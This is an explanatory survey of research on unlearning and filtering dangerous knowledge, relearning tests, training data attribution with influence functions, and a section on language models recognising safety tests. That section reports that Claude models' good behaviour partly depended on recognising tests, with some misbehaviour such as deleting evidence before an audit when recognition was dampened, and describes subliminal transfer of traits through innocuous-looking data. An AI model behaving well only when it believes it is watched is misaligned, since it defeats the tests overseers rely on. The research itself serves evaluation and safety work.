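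Shilov and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU relearned Wikipedia biology faster than models trained without biology articles. The RMU model matched the unfiltered model after 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles needed 92 million. Their own model, with its special weights set to zero, also needed 92 million. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from being slightly less capable overall, because in the later stages it relearned at about the same rate as a filtered model with the same general ability.

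Rathi and Radford got a similar result for medicine. In their largest models, recovering the capability after RMU took two-thirds as many tokens as after document filtering, and a thirteenth as many as after token filtering with placeholders. Yet before relearning, the RMU model had appeared to have much less medical knowledge than the filtered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, another method applied after training, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models resisted learning the dangerous knowledge through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Further training on Wikipedia text with no biology in it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken models must have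 kept the knowledge, because the Wikipedia text could not have taught it to them.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether working against a subject throughout training is more effective than filtering. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the text, from the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights. The middle column gives the rise in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text each model needed to predict held-out medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

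| Method | Rise in medical loss before relearning | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU did slightly better than filtering here but worse in the other two studies. The results differ because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. The comparison with suppression is more informative. Before relearning, the RMU model was the worst of the four at medicine, so a tester who looked only at the models' answers would have ranked it the safest. It then recovered with a fourteenth of the text the suppressed model needed.

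Slow relearning is harder to interpret than fast relearning. The suppressed model took 20 times as long to relearn as the model that was only filtered, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether it had less medical knowledge or held it in a form that slowed relearning. Relearning speed is therefore not a direct measure of a model's knowledge, though which explanation is right may not matter to someone worried about misuse.

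The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the definition of recovery, so a token count means little without the measure behind it. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resisting recovery after 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts every word of a medical article, which a model can probably improve at quickly by picking up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, and they used larger models and a narrower subject. Every model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, including the suppressed one, eventually reached the unfiltered model's level.

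### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers usually define successful unlearning by comparison with retraining. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, state the definition formally. D_f is the data to forget, D_r is the data to keep, and together they make up the training data D. An unlearning method U starts from the model trained on everything, A(D), and should produce the same kind of model as training on the kept data alone:

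U(A(D), D_f, D_r) ≈ A(D_r)

The standard makes sense because the retrained model never received the deleted data, so nothing it does can be due to that data. It especially suits privacy requests, where a person wants the model to be as it would have been without their records. Training involves chance, so the target is the range of models that retraining might produce. In practice, most tests check only whether the unlearned and retrained models give similar outputs.

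Models with similar outputs can have different internals. Suppose each model's output is a feature multiplied by a weight. In the retrained model, the feature is 1 and the weight is 2, and in the unlearned model the feature is 2 and the weight is 1, so both outputs are 2. Both models then take one training step on the same example, which raises each weight by 0.1 times the feature. The retrained model's weight becomes 2.1 and its output 2.1, while the unlearned model's weight becomes 1.2 and its output 2.4. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that if two models agree on every output but represent the inputs differently, a single update to the last layer can make them disagree.

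They also show that removing knowledge is not always enough to match a retrained model. In their example, a shortcut predicts the label everywhere. A more complicated feature also predicts it in the 99% of the data to be kept, but points the wrong way in the 1% to be forgotten. (The proof works for any share below half.) The feature is 99 times as strong in the small group, so the two groups cancel out:

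0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A model trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut. Without the 1%, the complicated feature becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it almost entirely. To match that model, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model something new. One common method trains on random labels for the forgotten data, but in this example the model still relies mainly on the shortcut however long the method runs. Another method, which raises the error on the forgotten data, does match the retrained model but can take nearly as long as retraining.

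Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes a small image classifier had learned. Most methods did well on the standard tests, but on the deleted images, none closely matched the features of models retrained without those classes. When the researchers reused the features to classify flowers, the retrained models got 90.3% right, while the unlearning methods scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. Methods that lacked more of the retrained models' features generally did worse. For one method, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that the missing features caused the drop.

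The method with the best flower score had hardly changed the original model's features, which is why it did well on flowers and badly at forgetting. When the researchers replaced the resulting model's last layer and trained it on half of the deleted images, it behaved much like the original model and unlike a retrained one.

Matching the retrained model is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for removing a dangerous capability, because the retrained model only shows what a model can learn from the remaining data, which may still be unsafe. If a retrained model can still work out the dangerous material from that data, an unlearned model that matches it perfectly can too. A model that resists relearning better than the filtered one, as Glarou and Jaggi's did, doesn't match the standard, but a developer would welcome the difference.

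### Whether unlearning reaches the right weights

A developer could be more confident in unlearning that changed the weights holding the knowledge. This is difficult to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Comparing the changed weights with an attribution method's estimate of where the knowledge is would show only whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

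In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by planting the knowledge themselves. They continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and restricted training on each group's details to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to use unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

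Boglioni and colleagues' precision score is the probability that a weight holding the details to be forgotten shows more sign of the unlearning than a weight chosen from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately, and 1 means it targeted the right weights perfectly. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that the researchers had given the location of the addresses, which scored 0.915. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even though the changes to its weights bear almost no relation to where the answer is stored.

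They then trained the unlearned models on other people's details and checked whether the forgotten email addresses reappeared. The method given the location of the facts in the model leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two leaked large portions. This suggests that precise changes erase knowledge more thoroughly. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the method given the location, so imprecise changes do not always leave knowledge easy to recover. The planted facts are also more neatly confined than knowledge from ordinary training, which may be spread so widely that no particular weights hold it. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training, as Shilov and colleagues do.

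### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering removes only the text that a classifier recognises, and Rathi and Radford point out that other text may help a model acquire the unwanted ability without mentioning the subject. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from stray phrases quoted in its English training documents. A larger model might need even fewer examples. In their experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse for models much larger than the ones they trained.

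A filtered model also learns much from related material. Roland and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories and left out certain topics, including deadlines. The filtered model still predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model did after 65% of its training, because predicting them mostly required ordinary language. Dangerous subjects depend more on specialised facts, but they overlap with legitimate science. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate two abilities that overlap substantially.

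Filtering also offers no protection when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that a model trained without a capability may acquire it through search tools.

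How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model that only repeats a dangerous document to offer limited help, because a user who can find the document can also read it. A model that could combine many documents into a working plan would be more worrying, but a test with one abstract per question does not measure that ability.

### Evidence for a release

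With closed weights, users can reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer should test the exact model it will offer, together with the search tools, documents and safeguards that users will have. Testers should try hard to draw out the capability, because a few refusals or wrong answers are weak evidence that it is gone. If the developer relies on unlearning, or has only switched off a removable module, the service must remain a barrier because the knowledge may still be in the weights. If customers can train the model further, the developer also needs to run relearning tests with the same kind of access that customers get.

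Relearning tests are useful even when customers cannot retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model's failure to recover a capability under many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the capability, and that such a model will be safer if someone gets past the other safeguards. Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later. A closed service can take advantage of this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it is working for trusted users.

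Releasing the weights openly requires much stronger evidence, because anyone can alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. The developer should run relearning tests on the weights it plans to publish, using several methods and measures. It should also test the effects of supplying the missing information and of ordinary further training, which users will do without bad intent. It should delete any removable module from the published file. Where possible, it should compare the results with those of a model that never received the material. For the largest models, that comparison would require a second full training run, so a developer will often have to make it on smaller ones. The result is then better evidence about the training procedure than about the model being released.

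Withstanding a fixed number of training steps does not make open weights safe. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and that continuing would cost an attacker little. They think good training material may be harder to get, and note that making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their tests can only show that the attacks they tried did not work, and someone else may find a better one. The developer therefore has to judge who might want the capability, what they could afford, and how much the model would help them beyond what they can already find elsewhere.

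## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, and an investigator wants to know which training examples led it to do so. Unlike a developer who filters out virology data, the investigator doesn't know in advance which examples to look for and has to work backwards from the incident. Researchers call this problem training data attribution. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples.

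### A new run, the original run and the finished model

Leave-out retraining is a retraining test in which the tester removes a set of examples S. Let m measure the behaviour, for example how often a model deletes files in a test. The effect of leaving out S is the difference between two averages over many runs:

effect = E[m(A(D without S))] − E[m(A(D))]

This describes the models that the training procedure tends to produce. An investigator may instead want to know how one particular model would have turned out if some training examples had been removed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this single-model attribution in *MAGIC*. They fix every random choice, including the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only removing examples can change the result.

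Many people have only a finished model, perhaps one they downloaded, and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that such people can measure how sensitive the model is now to a training example, but not what the example contributed during training. To measure this sensitivity, the tester trains the finished model a little further with and without the example, then compares the results, averaged over many random orders of the data.

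These three quantities can differ. Suppose the boiler's two gauges always agree, and training produces a controller that reads gauge 1 in half the runs and one that reads gauge 2 in the other half. In the run that produced the installed controller, one row of the log came up early and tipped the choice towards gauge 1. If the engineers repeat that run without the row, the controller reads gauge 2, so the row was decisive. Over many new runs without the row, half the controllers still read gauge 1, so the average effect is zero. Training the finished controller further without the row also has no effect, because the controller already makes no errors.

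An average over training runs can also hide how much the runs differ. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how removing an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one example shifted the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Ranking examples by their effect on the average would have put a different one first.

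For a dangerous behaviour, the variation between training runs may matter more than the average. Models will delete files in 5% of tests on average if every run produces a model that does so 5% of the time, or if one run in twenty produces a model that always does and the others produce models that never do. A developer who trains only one model faces a very different risk in each case.

### Influence functions step by step

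Retraining the model for every suspect set of examples would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result instead. The best-known method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s.

The method starts with weights θ* that give the lowest average loss on N training examples. Instead of deleting an example z outright, the analyst reduces its share of the average by a small amount ε, and it is gone when ε reaches 1/N. The best weights shift as ε grows, and the influence function assumes that they keep moving in a straight line at their initial rate:

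θ(ε) ≈ θ* + ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on z fastest. The weights tend to drift that way once z no longer holds them back. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the predicted shift small in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the whole data set. The analyst then uses the gradient of the behaviour, ∇m, to turn the shift in weights into a change in behaviour after deleting z:

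change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In the boiler's three-moment log, the correct valve settings were 2, 4 and 6. Suppose a program ignores the gauges and always uses one setting, θ. With squared error, the best setting is 4. For the moment with a correct setting of 6, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that deleting this moment would change θ to 4 + (1/3) × (−4/2), or about 3.33, while refitting on the other two moments gives 3. The predicted shift is too small because deleting a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 moments, it would be only 0.1% too small.

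### What the formula approximates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training has found it. Influence functions predict retraining well for some simple models that meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't meet it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the resulting mismatch with retraining to five sources, three of which accounted for most of it.

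One source of error is the starting point. The formula describes a shift from the trained weights, while retraining starts from random weights and can reach a different solution, because a deep network has many good sets of weights. Another is damping, a term that analysts add to H so that they can invert it, which penalises moving far from the current weights. Finally, developers usually stop training a network before the loss reaches its minimum, so training it further without z would change it even if z had no effect. The straight-line assumption and the shortcuts for computing H⁻¹ caused much smaller errors.

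Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely approximate another quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, a tester starts from the finished network and trains it to do worse on z, while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its weights. The table shows how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss for five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, measured as a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

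| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

In these networks, a high influence score means that the finished model would respond if someone trained it against that example. The score does little to predict what a single retraining run without the example would produce. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights, also describes the scores as approximations of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

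Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a different explanation for the poor agreement with retraining. Removing one example from a large data set barely changes the range of models that training might produce, so random differences between runs can be much larger than the effect of the removal. Influence functions might therefore predict the average change well but correlate poorly with single runs. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each deleted example, so noise could explain some of their low figures. But influence functions agreed closely with the PBRF, which also comes from single deletions. Both explanations probably apply, and averaging many retraining runs for each deletion would help separate them.

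Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a justification for influence functions that doesn't require a single best set of weights. An analyst can follow a training run step by step and calculate how counting one example slightly less would change each update. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the influence function as training continues, apart from shifts in directions that don't affect the loss. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

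### How well the estimates predict retraining

In the same concrete task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed a group of examples, retrained many times, and compared the results with the range of outcomes that the step-by-step calculation had predicted. The predictions were closer to the retrained models than the original models were. The method therefore beats assuming that the removal changes nothing, but that is a low standard, and the networks were small.

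Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the results of individual training runs much more accurately than earlier methods did. Their method works backwards through a training run to calculate exactly how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. They tested it by removing a random 1% of the training data, repeating the run with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

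The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which aim to predict an average over runs. The near-perfect scores also came from small random deletions. Accuracy fell as the share of deleted data rose towards 20%, because the method still assumes a straight-line response. An investigator would usually delete related examples, such as everything from one supplier, and these could change the model more than a random set of the same size. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model, so it provides no evidence about the much larger data set used to train the model first.

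Wei and colleagues tested estimates of a finished model's sensitivity by comparing them with the effects of further training. The simplest estimates, which compare gradients without using H, matched brief further training fairly well in some cases but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched the simple estimates' best accuracy. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. Even perfectly accurate estimates would not show whether an example had shaped the model during its original training.

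### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes recognise that they are in a safety test, so their good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use. Safety testers have tried to deal with this both by changing a trained model and by removing training material. The AI developer Anthropic studied the problem in two of its Claude models and published the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks.

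Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model 100 artificial scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, such as deleting evidence before an audit. In more than 80% of the scenarios, the model said that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. The researchers then dampened directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent tests, fiction or similar ideas. Dampening any of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and dampening some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios.

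Dampening ten random directions never caused misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. But the 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions, so chance may have inflated it. A direction could also carry information about ethics. Dampening raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without any dampening.

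This test can't show where the model learned to recognise tests. Anthropic suspected that some categories of its training material were responsible, and removed them for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 never trained on prompts resembling the artificial scenarios. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, an early version of the model mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose during training to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

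Opus 4.5 is a different model from Sonnet 4.5, and other parts of its training had changed, so this was not a controlled retraining test. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by a researcher whose test prompts Anthropic had used, says it's unclear whether dropping the artificial scenarios was the only change meant to reduce test recognition. Removing the suspected material did not stop Opus 4.5 from recognising tests. The material may still have affected Sonnet 4.5, because Opus 4.5 could have learned the same habit from something else.

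Test recognition has other plausible sources. Anthropic suspects training that encouraged Opus 4.5 to think about the motives behind a prompt. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as they trained to become more capable, in games and ability tests as well as safety tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites the Opus 4.5 result as evidence that test recognition emerges by itself rather than from a few badly designed training tasks. The result is consistent with that view, but also with Anthropic having missed some of the responsible material.

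Anthropic repeated the dampening experiment on Opus 4.5. The model again mentioned tests less often, but misbehaviour rose only slightly and only in some settings, and dampening random directions sometimes had effects of similar size. Opus 4.5 may therefore mention tests as often as Sonnet 4.5 while its behaviour depends less on recognising them. The comparison is rough because the directions and scenarios differed, and the dampening may not have suppressed recognition that the model didn't mention.

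A developer would have to run a controlled retraining test to find out what the removed material does. The issue persists. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### A trait with no visible trace in the data

Anthropic chose what to remove partly by how closely it resembled the test scenarios. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows why the visible content of data can be a poor guide to its effects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, yet the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and starts answers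 with phrases like "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. It appeared even after they filtered out references to the trait, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore have this effect only on a model sufficiently similar to the one that produced them, and don't contain a message about cats that any reader could decode.

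The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, training on the same numbers could pass on the trait with one method but not another. Outsiders can't easily check this for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

An investigator who searched the student's training data for cats would find nothing and might wrongly rule the data out. Leave-out retraining would reveal the connection if the investigator removed the whole set of numbers, but would probably miss it if they removed one sequence at a time, as with redundant cues. Training another student on numbers from the same teacher without the instruction about cats would show whether the trait came from that instruction or from training on numbers in general.

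A keyword search can also turn up documents that didn't cause the behaviour. The training data might contain many documents about cats that have nothing to do with how the student behaves. Developers can make the real source easier to find by recording which model produced each piece of artificial data and what instructions it was given, because this may not be clear from the text itself.

### Investigating an incident and planning the next model

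An investigator who wants to know whether a batch of data caused the agent to delete files needs that model's training history. The developer can provide it by keeping the data, the training code, the starting weights and a record of the random choices. The investigator can then repeat the run without the batch. If the new model doesn't delete files, the batch made the difference in that run. If it does, the investigator should also try removing related batches together, in case they were enough to cause the deletions without the first one.

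Repeating all of a large model's training will often take too much computation. For each output it explains, Ilyas and Engstrom's method takes three to five times as much computation as one training run, which could be feasible for fine-tuning when there is only one incident to explain. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many ordinary procedures don't, and an extreme example is the boiler's controller, which one row switched from one gauge to the other. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis there, but then the analysis can't detect the effects of earlier data.

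An outsider with only the published weights can't recover this history. Influence scores can still pick out a few suspicious examples from millions. Bae and colleagues show that the scores can find mislabelled examples, which doesn't require predicting the result of retraining. The outsider would need the developer's cooperation to claim that a suspicious example caused the incident.

A developer deciding whether to use the batch again needs to predict how new runs will turn out. This requires leave-out retraining, probably at a smaller scale, and looking at how much the results vary as well as their averages. Repeating the old run is not enough, since the batch may have mattered only because of where it fell in that run's random order. If so, leaving it out won't make the next model any less likely to delete files, and the developer will have to change something else.
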